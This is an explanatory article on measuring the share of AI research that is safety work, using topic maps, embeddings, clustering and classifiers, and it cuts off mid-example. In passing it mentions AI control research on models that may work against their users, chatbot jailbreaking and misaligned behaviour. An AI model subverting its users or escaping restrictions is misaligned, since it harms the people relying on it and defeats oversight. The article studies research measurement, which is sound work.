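# Mapping AI research into topic clusters to measure how much of it is safety work

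## What a topic map of AI research is, and the share it is used to measure

A topic map is a picture of a body of research in which each paper is a point. Papers on similar subjects lie close together, and a dense group of points counts as a topic. A computer places the points by comparing the papers' texts or the works they cite, so nobody has to choose the topics beforehand. Researchers have made such maps of artificial intelligence (AI) research, and one use of them is to estimate what share of that research is about safety, which roughly means keeping AI systems from doing things that nobody intended.

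*The landscape of biomedical research* shows how large such a map can be. It maps the abstracts of 21 million English-language articles from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, in two dimensions. The map is meant for questions that a keyword search can't answer, such as which fields border on each other and how a new method spreads between them.

Measuring the share of AI research that is safety work takes seven steps. The researcher first collects the papers, usually just titles and abstracts, into a set called the corpus. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. Lists that long are hard to group, so a second program reduces each one to a few dozen numbers, or to two for a picture, while keeping similar papers close together as far as possible. A third program finds the clusters,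 and may leave many papers outside all of them. A person or, often now, another language model reads a few papers from each cluster and labels it. The researcher then counts the safety papers and divides by the total number of papers. Finally, the researcher checks the count against papers that people have read and classified.

For *AI Safety Landscape*, a project for an introductory course, the developer moiri-gamboni carried out the first five steps on 112,313 AI papers from the repository arXiv. The developer converted each paper into a list of 2,048 numbers, then reduced the list to 37 numbers. The clustering program found 153 groups and left about half of the papers ungrouped. A language model read the ten papers nearest the middle of each group, named the group, and scored its relevance to AI safety from 0 to 1.

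### From citation maps to text embeddings

People mapped science before they used computers to do it. According to *Mapping the biomedical sciences using Medical Subject Headings*, Bernal drew the first map by hand, using his own expert judgement. Later methods counted citations. In 1963, Kessler proposed linking papers that share references (bibliographic coupling). Ten years later, according to *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015), Marshakova and Small introduced co-citation, which links two papers when later papers cite them together.

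Small and Griffith built maps from co-citations in 1974, and *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) describes their method. They weighted the link between two papers by the number of papers citing both. They then removed every link below a threshold and treated each group of papers that was still connected as an area of science. For example, if thirty papers cite both A and B but only two cite both B and C, a threshold of ten puts A and B in the same area and leaves C out.

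Co-word analysis followed in the early 1980s, using shared terms the way co-citation used shared citations. Later, topic models described each paper as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. In *Representing the disciplinary structure of physics*, Constantino, Kojaku and colleagues (2023) point out two weaknesses of these models: the analyst has to fix the number of topics in advance, and the models ignore word order. Embeddings avoid both problems. An early embedding-based map, in *Semantic maps and metrics for science using deep transformer encoders* (2021), laid out the biomedical papers of 2009 using only their titles and abstracts.

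Citations can still work better than text for mapping topics. Constantino and colleagues embedded physics papers using each and tested which embeddings better recovered the subject codes that the papers' authors had chosen. The best citation-based embeddings beat the text-based ones. The comparison somewhat favored citations, since many of the papers had no abstract to embed and the text models date from 2014 and 2019. But the two kinds of map do differ, so a percentage measured on one may not match the percentage measured on the other.

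### The safety share

The quantity that this is all for is a fraction:

safety share = number of safety papers ÷ number of AI papers

The count of safety papers and the count of all AI papers have to come from the same corpus and period. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes both. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety with at least one author at an American organisation, and 261,681 on AI as a whole, which gives an American safety share of 4.5%. The same calculation for China is 6,772 out of 459,932, or 1.5%. ETO also gives each country's percentage of the world total, which implies a worldwide safety share of about 3%. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical applications at roughly 10% of English-language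 AI research over the same years.

These are pooled shares, which divide the number of safety papers from several years by the number of all AI papers from the same years. An annual share covers one year. The difference matters whenever a field is growing. For example, if one year has 1,000 AI papers, 10 of them on safety, and the next has 3,000, 150 of them on safety, the annual shares are 1% and 5%. The pooled share is 160 out of 4,000, or 4%, which is higher than the 3% average of the two annual shares because the second year has more papers. While the annual share is rising, the pooled share is always below the latest year's share.

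*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), written largely by AI researchers, cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety as a sign of how little effort goes into it. The paper then calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. However, safety's share of publications may differ from its share of spending. If safety papers cost less to produce than other AI papers, its share of spending could be much smaller than its share of papers, and if they cost more, it could be larger.

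The news outlet Semafor reported ETO's first estimate of 2%, and its writer argued that legislators would get further by funding AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI bill. The same article gives reasons for not relying too heavily on the share. Companies do not publish all of their safety work, and the number of safety articles is large for a young field. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 over 2017–2022, with four times as many in 2022 as in 2017. The share stayed small because AI research as a whole is so large and was also growing.

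The breakdown by topic is more useful to funders than the total share. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* clusters the literature on alignment, the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. It suggests that funding agencies compare such clusters with expert overviews and look for neglected areas where the two disagree. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the policy institute IAPS, sorts 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to show what the companies are working on. People choosing what to work on may find the map more useful than any number. The course project with 153 clusters began because its maker wanted to see how the areas of AI safety fit together, and the best existing chart dated from 2017.

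### Two figures that do not match

Estimates of the safety share differ. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts it at about 2% of AI research, based on articles from 2018 to 2023. In a count of papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, the share was 8.3%.

The two figures differ in corpus, period, method and definition. ETO's covers six years of English-language AI research of every kind, most of it not from elite conferences, and uses a classifier, a model that labels each paper separately as safety research or not. The conference figure covers a single, much later year, and a general-purpose language model classified the papers. ETO's definition of safety research is very broad and includes fairness and explainability, while the conference count put most of that work into separate categories. The conference figure is higher despite its narrower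 definition, so differences in corpus, period or method must account for the gap and outweigh the effect of the definition.

### Three ways to score a count

Some of any such gap may be error, which has standard terms to describe it. Suppose 10 of the 100 papers in a corpus are really about safety, and a classifier marks 12 as safety papers.

| | Safety papers | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
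| Marked as safety | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Left unmarked | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the fraction of marked papers that are safety papers (8 of 12, or 67%). Recall is the fraction of safety papers that the classifier marked (8 of 10, or 80%). Specificity is the fraction of non-safety papers that it did not mark (86 of 90, or about 96%). The estimated share is 12% and the true share is 10%, because the classifier wrongly marked four papers and missed only two.

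Even with a specificity of 96%, a classifier can overestimate the share of safety papers when they are rare. If only 2 papers in 100 were about safety, a classifier with the same recall and specificity would wrongly mark about four others as safety papers. It would mark about six in total, three times the true number. Published estimates of the safety share are in this low range.

### Subject and purpose

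Better software will not remove a further difficulty with maps, which is that clusters group papers by subject and vocabulary, while safety research is defined partly by its purpose. ETO defines it as research meant to ensure that AI systems do their intended job, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world use. That definition normally excludes a paper on a generally more accurate training method, although accuracy has some bearing on reliability. It also excludes a paper on using AI to prevent crime, however often the abstract mentions safety.

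Safety papers don't necessarily form their own clusters, because papers with similar wording can have different purposes. For example, two researchers may both write about teaching robots by demonstration, one because she worries about machines that pursue the wrong goal and the other because he wants a warehouse robot that is easier to train. Their abstracts may be nearly interchangeable, and a map will put them side by side. A paper on images that fool a classifier and a paper on auditing AI companies may share a purpose but have little vocabulary in common, so they will probably land far apart.

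Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched CSET's Map of Science for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having a system learn its goal from people instead of being given it). At the time, the map grouped papers by citation links alone. A keyword search found 42 candidate clusters, which they narrowed to 13 by looking at titles. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 to estimate what percentage of its papers were relevant to safety. The estimates ranged from 12% to 96%. A cluster's percentage is the precision an analyst would get by counting the whole cluster as safety research.

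The top cluster had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Here subject and purpose nearly coincide. The bottom cluster had 339 papers on "disentanglement", a way of training models whose internal representations line up with real-world concepts. That makes a model easier to interpret, but researchers often pursue it for other reasons. Including this cluster would have added about 40 safety papers and 300 others. Toner and Acharya excluded every cluster below 40%, including this one, and so lost its safety papers.

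They found reward learning the hardest area to classify. The largest cluster there held 2,252 papers, mostly on learning from demonstrations. They counted 68% of these papers as relevant but called the inclusion of such work a borderline decision. Excluding it would have brought the figure below half. They had the impression that much of the research in the reward-learning clusters was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

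Counting whole clusters also lowers recall, because it misses relevant papers in other clusters. Toner and Acharya note that some reward-learning papers, for example, probably sit in a general cluster on deep reinforcement learning. They arrived at a share of less than 1% by comparing the 15,197 papers in their eight final clusters with the more than 1.9 million in all the clusters made up mostly of AI papers. The 15,197 figure includes irrelevant papers in the eight clusters and omits relevant ones elsewhere, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel. Toney and Probasco had the same problem when they mapped research on trustworthy AI. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports that they picked out 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles matched their search, and warned that these did not contain all the relevant research.

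Using a language model to judge which clusters are safety work does not solve the problem. In moiri-gamboni's project, the model gave a safety score of 0.90 to a cluster of 1,593 papers on motion planning for self-driving cars, and 0.80 to a cluster of 240 papers on diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms. The first score can be defended, since a crash is an adverse side effect, but the second cluster looks like an ordinary medical application. A cut-off at 0.80 would count both clusters as AI safety, adding 1,833 papers. By comparison, the only cluster with a perfect score, on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, has 334.

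## Deciding what counts as safety research and collecting the papers

The field has no agreed definition of safety research, so whether a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars counts depends on the definition used. ETO points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading repositories, so it wrote its own definition with subject experts at CSET. Staff tested the definition by labelling articles, revised it over several rounds, and then trained a classifier on their labels.

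### ETO's definition

ETO's definition refers to a system's intended job and its side effects in real-world use because good test results may not carry over to deployment. Data in deployment can differ from the training data, and people may feed the system malicious inputs. Most of the hard cases depend on how ETO explains the definition's individual terms.

A paper counts as safety research only if safety is its main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. The paper's connection to safety also has to be direct. A paper arguing that developers should prefer utilitarianism to other ethical theories probably doesn't count, but a paper on methods for making an AI system follow utilitarian values probably does.

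Authors seldom state what a system is intended to do, so ETO assumes that nobody intends what a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, designers of self-driving cars don't intend the cars to kill people, and designers of credit-scoring algorithms don't intend illegal discrimination. On this assumption, a biased system is failing at its intended job, so fairness research fits the definition. Side effects count only if they result directly from what a deployed system does, so the definition excludes a paper on how large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise some governments, though some readers would call that a safety concern.

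ETO normally includes work on robustness, explainability, reward specification (giving a system the right goal), alignment with human values and intentions, unwanted bias, monitoring and control, and testing in deployment conditions. It normally leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, polls of researchers, and bibliometric studies, which measure research through its publications.

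ETO's definition of safety research includes governance measures that affect a system's performance or side effects, along with the training of users and developers. But it says public policy research is less likely to qualify, even when it discusses safety, because this research usually aims to change developers' incentives rather than work out how to build or deploy a safe system. When a paper's argument or subject is unclear, ETO leaves it out.

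ETO calls the definition deliberately broad and warns that readers who care mostly about longer-term risks may have different research in mind. Toner and Acharya, also at CSET, had earlier described AI safety as research to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behaviour in AI systems. Their definition is easier to remember but leaves unclear whether a paper on AI treaties counts.

### A narrower rule, and a rule about motives

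The count of conference papers, published as *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, uses a narrower rule. A language model reads each title and abstract and picks one of four classes:

- AI safety, which covers misalignment and the risks of frontier (that is, the most capable) systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Only the AI safety class counts towards the share. It has 17 subdomains, including alignment training, adversarial robustness, scalable oversight, and policy and governance.

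Under this rule a paper's class can depend on its authors' choice of words. Interpretability and explainability research both study why a model produces a given output, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. In the conference count, interpretability is the largest subdomain of safety, but explainability is in a different class. The count's makers say the boundary is inherently fuzzy, and they have published their full rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper so others can check.

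The six invented abstracts below show where the two rules give different results. The verdicts are based on ETO's rules of thumb and the names of the conference count's classes and subdomains, and either classifier might label a particular abstract differently.

| Invented abstract | ETO's definition | Conference count |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that keeps an image classifier accurate when an attacker alters a few pixels | Safety (robustness) | Safety (adversarial robustness) |
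| A model of human preferences that a chatbot in training can't easily exploit | Safety (reward specification) | Safety (alignment training) |
| An audit of a credit-scoring model that rejects more qualified applicants from one ethnic group | Safety (bias) | Not safety (ethics and fairness) |
| A heat map that shows doctors which part of a scan led to a diagnosis | Safety (explainability) | Not safety (truthfulness, reliability and explainability) |
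| A plan for inspecting data centres under an international AI treaty | Not safety (public policy) | Safety (policy and governance) |
| A research agenda for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | Not safety (research agenda) | Safety (scalable oversight) |

Each rule counts four of the six papers as safety research, but only two papers count under both. Two maps could therefore show the same share of safety research while counting largely different papers. In real corpora, ETO's rule counts more papers, because work on fairness and explainability is far more common than treaty proposals. The conference count includes only 26 papers on policy and governance from eight years of proceedings, while a single explainability cluster in moiri-gamboni's map has 2,262 papers.

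Papers can also be classified by motive instead of topic. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its compilers called some papers by the machine-learning researcher Hendrycks very borderline. The compiler thought highly of the work, but expected that it would have happened even if nobody did research in order to make transformative AI safe.

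This test fits the idea that safety research is defined by its purpose better than a list of topics does. But neither a classifier nor a clustering program can apply it, because abstracts rarely show what their authors would have done in a different world. The compilers mostly found papers by asking safety organisations for their output and following the references in review articles. This method suits a reading list, but it probably misses researchers with no ties to those organisations, and it doesn't provide the total number of AI papers needed to calculate the share that is safety work.

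### Counting all AI papers

The total number of AI papers is no easier to determine than the number of safety papers. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) applied four methods of finding AI papers to the same 72.6 million publications, all from 2010 or later and each linked by citation to at least one other.

The simplest method searches titles and abstracts for any of 104 English or 35 Chinese terms. The "fields of study" method compares a paper's embedding with those of texts describing academic subfields, and counts the paper if AI or machine learning is among its three closest matches. The "arXiv classifier" is a language model trained on arXiv's subject categories, which authors assign to their own papers and volunteer moderators check. Schoeberl and colleagues treated six categories as AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, computation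 and language, robotics, and multiagent systems. The last method uses the citation-based clusters in CSET's Map of Science, and counts every paper in any cluster where most papers appear to be about AI.

| Method | AI papers found | Recall on papers from top AI conferences | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 44% | 80% | 64% |
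| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Map of Science | 1.73 million | 76% | 89% | 72% |

The largest total is 57% higher than the smallest. A corpus with 50,000 safety papers would have a safety share of 1.8% using the largest total and 2.9% using the smallest, even if everyone agreed on what counts as safety research.

The fields-of-study method and the arXiv classifier have totals that differ by only about 8,000 papers, yet each finds just 56% of the papers that the other finds. Of the 5 million papers found by at least one of the four methods, all four found about 595,000. The choice of method also changes China's apparent share of the field. Of the papers found by keyword search, 44% have an author at a Chinese institution, compared with 35% of those found through the Map of Science.

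A method's precision and recall show how far off its total is likely to be, because the number of papers it finds divided by the true number equals recall divided by precision. For keyword search on arXiv, that is 0.62 ÷ 0.79, or 0.78, so the method undercounts AI papers by about a fifth. If the count of safety papers were right, a true safety share of 2% would come out at about 2.5%. For the arXiv classifier, the ratio is 0.87 ÷ 0.89, or 0.98, because its many mistakes about individual papers nearly cancel in the total.

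The arXiv comparison is biased towards the classifier, which learned from the same kind of labels, although Schoeberl and colleagues tested it on papers it had not seen. The conference test is a little unfair to all four methods because it counts every paper at 13 conferences as AI, including conferences on data mining and the web. For example, the classifier was arguably right to reject a study of Silk Road, the anonymous online marketplace. Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the classifier for English text and keyword search for Chinese.

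Keyword lists also go out of date. CSET drew up its terms in 2019 and 2020, and they include "support vector machine" and "random forest" but neither "language model" nor "transformer". A recent paper on jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its restrictions) could easily contain none of the terms. This gap especially matters when measuring how much AI research is safety work, because so much recent safety research is about language models.

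Errors in finding AI papers can affect the numerator too. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its labels on individual papers, ETO runs its safety classifier only on papers that its AI classifier has accepted. A safety paper that the AI classifier rejects is therefore missing from both the safety count and the AI count. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 AI papers are about safety, a share of 5%. If the AI classifier accepts 87% of the other 1,900 papers but only 60 of the 100 safety papers, the measured share is 60 out of 1,713, or 3.5%, even if the safety classifier makes no mistakes.

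Governance papers are the most likely to drop out this way. Schoeberl and colleagues trained their classifier to treat any arXiv paper outside the six categories as not AI. Those categories don't include Computers and Society, an obvious category for AI policy papers, so a governance paper filed only there would have trained the classifier to reject similar papers.

### What each source leaves out

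Most mappers start with arXiv because it is large, free and easy to download in bulk. Researchers post papers there, often before peer review, and had posted 2,980,812 by March 2026, according to *Monthly Submissions*. Schoeberl and colleagues found Chinese text in only about 2% of arXiv papers. Physics Today reported that arXiv has decided to require an English version of every submission, partly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read.

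The mix of papers on arXiv is changing quickly. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and attributes part of the increase to AI tools. Submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence category, grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider. Unless safety submissions to cs.AI grew as fast, their share of the category fell, even if people were doing more safety research.

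Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted no more than two submissions a month from any one person. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science on record depend on volunteer moderators' time. Because of the limit, paper counts from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable. The effect may be small, since a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it.

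OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, covers many works that aren't on arXiv. ETO publishes free labels for it each month, including one for AI and one for AI safety, so anyone can calculate a share close to ETO's own. The subject labels are blank for works with no title or abstract in English. For *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) looked up about 138,000 computer-science papers from arXiv in OpenAlex and found 82% of them. One of them also checked small samples by hand and found wrong topics for 2 of 20 papers and errors in 9 of 20 author profiles, mostly because OpenAlex had merged people with similar names. OpenAlex is therefore safer to use for counting papers than for counting their authors.

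ETO's own figures come from CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, which combines several databases and removes duplicates. In 2023 these included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database, and about a fifth of the publications that Schoeberl and colleagues used had Chinese text. But ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac says that Chinese policies have made such data hard to get and that the corpus now holds relatively few Chinese-language publications. The Almanac therefore counts only articles with an English title or abstract. The Chinese safety share of 1.5% covers only those articles, so the share for all Chinese research could be higher or lower.

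Like any public corpus, the Almanac also lacks research that companies and armed forces never publish, and ETO says it has no way of knowing how much of it there is. A safety share based on publications will be too low if companies keep a larger fraction of their safety work private than of their other AI research, and too high if they keep a smaller fraction private.

Conference proceedings are the tidiest source. OpenReview, a website, has the papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These are all machine-learning conferences, so the researcher can count every paper as AI without a classifier. The corpus is small (55,794 papers for 2019 to 2026) and selective, since the three conferences reject between 70% and 80% of submissions. The conference count omits preprints, reports, blog posts and workshop papers, which researchers present at smaller meetings alongside the main programme. The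 researchers who made the count say that a large part of safety work appears in those forms. They suggest reading their result as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, which seems right.

Much of the safety work that never becomes a paper is posted on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum or on AI companies' websites. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes an ongoing attempt to add forum and blog posts to a database of papers, starting from an existing dataset of alignment writing. Adding posts improves a map of safety topics, but it inflates the measured share of AI research that is safety work, because nobody has a matching collection of blog posts about the rest of AI. For example, if 100 of 5,000 papers are on safety, the share is 2%. Adding 500 safety posts raises it to 600 out of 5,500, or about 11%.

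Even a search limited to a few companies can miss papers. In the comments on the forum post *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, one of the IAPS survey's authors asked a reader for links to Google DeepMind interpretability papers that the survey had missed.

### Duplicates, withdrawn papers and category filters

Researchers often publish the same work as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, and a corpus with several sources may hold all three. These duplicates distort the measured share of safety work if safety papers have more or fewer copies on average than other papers, and the error can be large. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI papers are about safety, and that each safety paper appears twice while other papers appear 1.5 times on average. The corpus then has 100 safety records out of 1,525, and the measured share is 6.6% instead of 5%.

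Comparing identifiers is not enough to remove duplicates, since a preprint and its published version usually have different ones. Comparing titles helps, but authors change them. In the conference count, the full texts of 45 ICML papers could not be retrieved because their titles had changed significantly between the first and final versions. Forum posts can also vary between copies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* appeared on two forums with small differences in wording, so a program that looked for identical texts would count it twice. A more reliable method is to compare authors and simplified titles, then have a person check pairs with nearly identical abstracts.

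Withdrawn papers also need removing, because arXiv keeps a record of them. The developer moiri-gamboni found that arXiv supplies its records in two formats, and that the one listing authors separately doesn't clearly mark withdrawn papers. He or she therefore downloaded the other format too and used its version histories to work out which papers the authors had withdrawn.

A category filter caused a worse error in the same project. The developer had collected records for 712,724 computer-science papers and, to make the number manageable, kept only those with cs.AI among their categories. This left 112,313 papers for the map, about one in six. The developer realised only later that many safety papers are filed under cs.LG, the machine-learning category, but not cs.AI. One is "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", which is about getting safe results from a model that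 may be working against its users.

The cs.AI category is narrower than its name suggests, which makes this an easy mistake. arXiv describes it, in a passage quoted by Schoeberl and colleagues, as covering all of AI except vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems and language, which have their own categories. A paper on training large neural networks may therefore be listed only in cs.LG, the machine learning category. The developer called the cs.AI filter a major mistake and blamed it for gaps in the finished map, which had no cluster on existential risk and none on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification).

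A filter like this removes papers from both the safety count and the total, so the share could be too high or too low. Collecting all six AI categories and counting each paper once, however many categories it has, fixes this. To find governance papers and attacks on AI systems, a mapper would also need Computers and Society and the cryptography and security category. Most papers in those two may have nothing to do with AI, so a classifier would have to pick out the ones that do.

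### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has had another gap in its coverage, mainly of governance papers. *Attention Authors* (2025), a post on arXiv's blog, announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. HKUST Library explains that moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. arXiv said that AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. 404 Media reported that arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of old rules, but Elazar and Antoniak consider it a new policy in practice.

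They also estimated which fields it would affect most. They used a language model to identify reviews, surveys and position papers from the titles and abstracts of about 138,000 computer-science papers from 2020 to 2025. These made up 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society, compared with 15.8% in artificial intelligence, 5.7% in machine learning and 2.4% in computer vision. When they sorted the papers by OpenAlex topic, "safety research" had the highest share of any topic with at least 100 papers, at 59.7%. OpenAlex did not design that label for AI safety, so it may not match either of the definitions above, but papers of this kind are clearly at risk.

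Suppose that 200 of 10,000 AI papers (2%) are about governance. If 49% of the governance papers and 6% of the others are reviews or position papers, and arXiv rejects all of them, 9,314 papers remain, of which 102 are about governance. The governance share falls to 1.1%, even though researchers are writing the same papers as before.

That is close to a worst case, because papers that pass peer review can still go on arXiv later. Computers and Society also includes education and other subjects whose rates may differ from that of AI governance. arXiv doesn't publish data on the papers it rejects, so Elazar and Antoniak measured how many papers of this kind it had carried before the rule. Someone at arXiv told them that the first filter checks only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides on the papers it flags. So an empirical governance study with an abstract that reads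 like an argument could at least be delayed.

The rule does little to remove AI-written papers from the denominator. Elazar and Antoniak ran a commercial detector on abstracts and estimated that AI had generated 4,783 of the computer-science reviews and position papers posted in 2025, and more than five times as many of the other papers (26,801). Both numbers may be too high, because the detector flagged only 58% of such papers when they gave it the full text.

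ETO's definition of safety research would lose few policy papers or research agendas because it already leaves most of them out, but it could lose reviews of technical safety topics, which it does count. A definition with a governance class, like the conference count's, would lose more if someone applied it to arXiv. Some of the missing papers will appear elsewhere. For example, the Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors to post their reviews and position papers there. Someone mapping the research can recover such papers from a broader catalogue such as OpenAlex, as long as the other AI papers come from the same catalogue.

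## Turning papers into vectors

The later steps of the mapping use only the papers' embeddings, so if a safety paper and an ordinary machine-learning paper have nearly the same embedding, no clustering program can separate them.

### From words to one vector

In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe a current Google model that people can download and run themselves. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 512 numbers for each one. These lists pass through the 24 layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Each layer adjusts every token's list based on the other tokens, so "reward" gets different numbers in a paper on chatbots than in one on the brain. The model then averages the lists into a single list of 512 numbers, however long the text is. Finally, it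 converts this list into a vector of 768 numbers and rescales it to a length of 1.

*SPECTER* (Cohan, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) introduces a model for scientific papers that uses the final list of numbers for a special marker at the start of the text, instead of averaging the lists for all the tokens. Models also differ in their number of dimensions, though extra dimensions sometimes add little. Google trained EmbeddingGemma 2 so that users can keep only the first part of each vector, and cutting it from 768 numbers to 128 lowers the average score on English clustering tasks only from 55.4 to 54.3.

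### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), then a · b = 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If c = (4, −3), then a · c = 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity of a and c is 0.

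Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so (6, 8) is as similar to b as (3, 4) is. If all vectors have length 1, as in EmbeddingGemma 2, ranking papers by cosine similarity gives the same order as ranking them by straight-line distance.

### Training on citations

A model that has only learned to predict words gives poor embeddings of whole papers. Cohan and colleagues tested SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, on tasks that included classifying papers and predicting citations. Its embeddings averaged 59.6 out of 100. After they trained it further on citations, the average rose to 80.0.

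This further training is contrastive, meaning that it uses examples of texts that belong together and texts that don't. Each example has a query paper, a paper that it cites and a paper that it doesn't cite. The model's error on the example, called the loss, is:

loss = max(0, d(query, cited) − d(query, uncited) + margin)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and the margin is 1. Suppose the cited paper is 0.8 from the query and the uncited paper is 1.5 away. The loss is 0.8 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.3, and training reduces it by moving the query closer to the cited paper and further from the uncited one. Once the uncited paper is at least 1.8 away, the loss is zero and the example no longer affects training.

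Cohan and colleagues used about 684,000 of these examples. Some of the uncited papers were chosen at random, and others were harder cases, which one of the query paper's references cited but the query paper itself didn't. Without the harder cases, the average score fell to 78.4. SPECTER needs citations only for training, so it can embed a paper that nobody has cited yet.

Training on citations probably makes safety research harder to find. A safety paper on reward models, which score another model's answers during training, will mostly cite other work on reward models, whether or not that work was meant to improve safety. The training loss gives all of these papers similar vectors.

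*SciRepEval* (2022) introduced SPECTER2, a successor to SPECTER that was trained on several tasks and can produce different embeddings of the same paper for different uses, such as classification and search. It isn't clearly better than SPECTER at recognising subjects. *SemCSE* (2025) reports that the basic version of SPECTER2 scored 42.2 on classifying papers by field of study, compared with 42.4 for SPECTER, and 86.8 on assigning medical subject headings, compared with 85.5 for SPECTER.

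General-purpose models learn from much more varied pairs. EmbeddingGemma 2 trained on pairs such as questions and their answers, search queries and web pages, and descriptions and computer code. Its contrastive training raised the similarity between the two texts in each pair relative to their similarity with other texts in the same batch. The model also learned to copy the embeddings of a larger Google model.

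### How well embeddings recover arXiv's categories

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) includes tasks that test whether clusters of embeddings match arXiv's subject categories. The score, called the V-measure, is the harmonic mean of homogeneity (the degree to which each cluster contains papers from only one category) and completeness (the degree to which each category's papers fall in the same cluster). In a similar test with a different set of topics, Cohan and colleagues found a homogeneity of 0.41 and a completeness of 0.72 for SPECTER, which gives a V-measure of 0.52. SciBERT scored 0.19 and 0.63, which gives a V-measure of 0.29.

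*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten large language models on small versions of the MTEB tasks, each with about 1,000 papers. The table shows some of its arXiv results, with V-measures multiplied by 100.

| Model | Titles and abstracts | Titles only |
|---|---|---|
| GTE-Qwen2-7B (best embedding model) | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 62.5 | 61.1 |
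| EmbeddingGemma (first version) | 57.9 | 53.9 |
| BGE-M3 (worst embedding model) | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (large language model) | 60.1 | 62.5 |

The choice of embedding model matters. Using a large language model to group the papers directly gives similar results to a good embedding model but costs far more. One run of the whole benchmark cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with $0.11 for an embedding model of similar overall quality. Gemini also needed all the papers in a single prompt, which is impractical for a real map because the titles and abstracts in moiri-gamboni's project came to 28.7 million tokens.

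Recent progress on these tasks has been slow. On MTEB's own version of the title-and-abstract task, *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) reports 63.6, and Schechter Vera and colleagues report 63.7 for its 2026 successor. With titles alone, the score rose from 59.6 to 60.6. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, where the first EmbeddingGemma scores 57.9. Some of the remaining error may come from the categories, because many papers could reasonably go in more than one.

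The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model separates safety papers from the rest of machine learning, because arXiv has no category for AI safety. A model could match arXiv's categories perfectly and still mix the two.

### What similarity picks up

An embedding combines information about a paper's method, application, vocabulary and probably style, since nothing in the training described above would make the model ignore style. A paper's purpose affects the embedding only through its effect on the wording.

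Take three invented papers. One presents a reward model meant to prevent misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the developers didn't intend. Another presents a reward model meant to raise a benchmark score. The third proposes regulations to deal with misaligned behaviour. Suppose an embedding had just four numbers, each measuring how much of the abstract is about one subject. (The individual numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings.)

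| Paper | Reward models | Chatbot training | Misaligned behaviour | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reward model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Benchmark reward model | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance proposal | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

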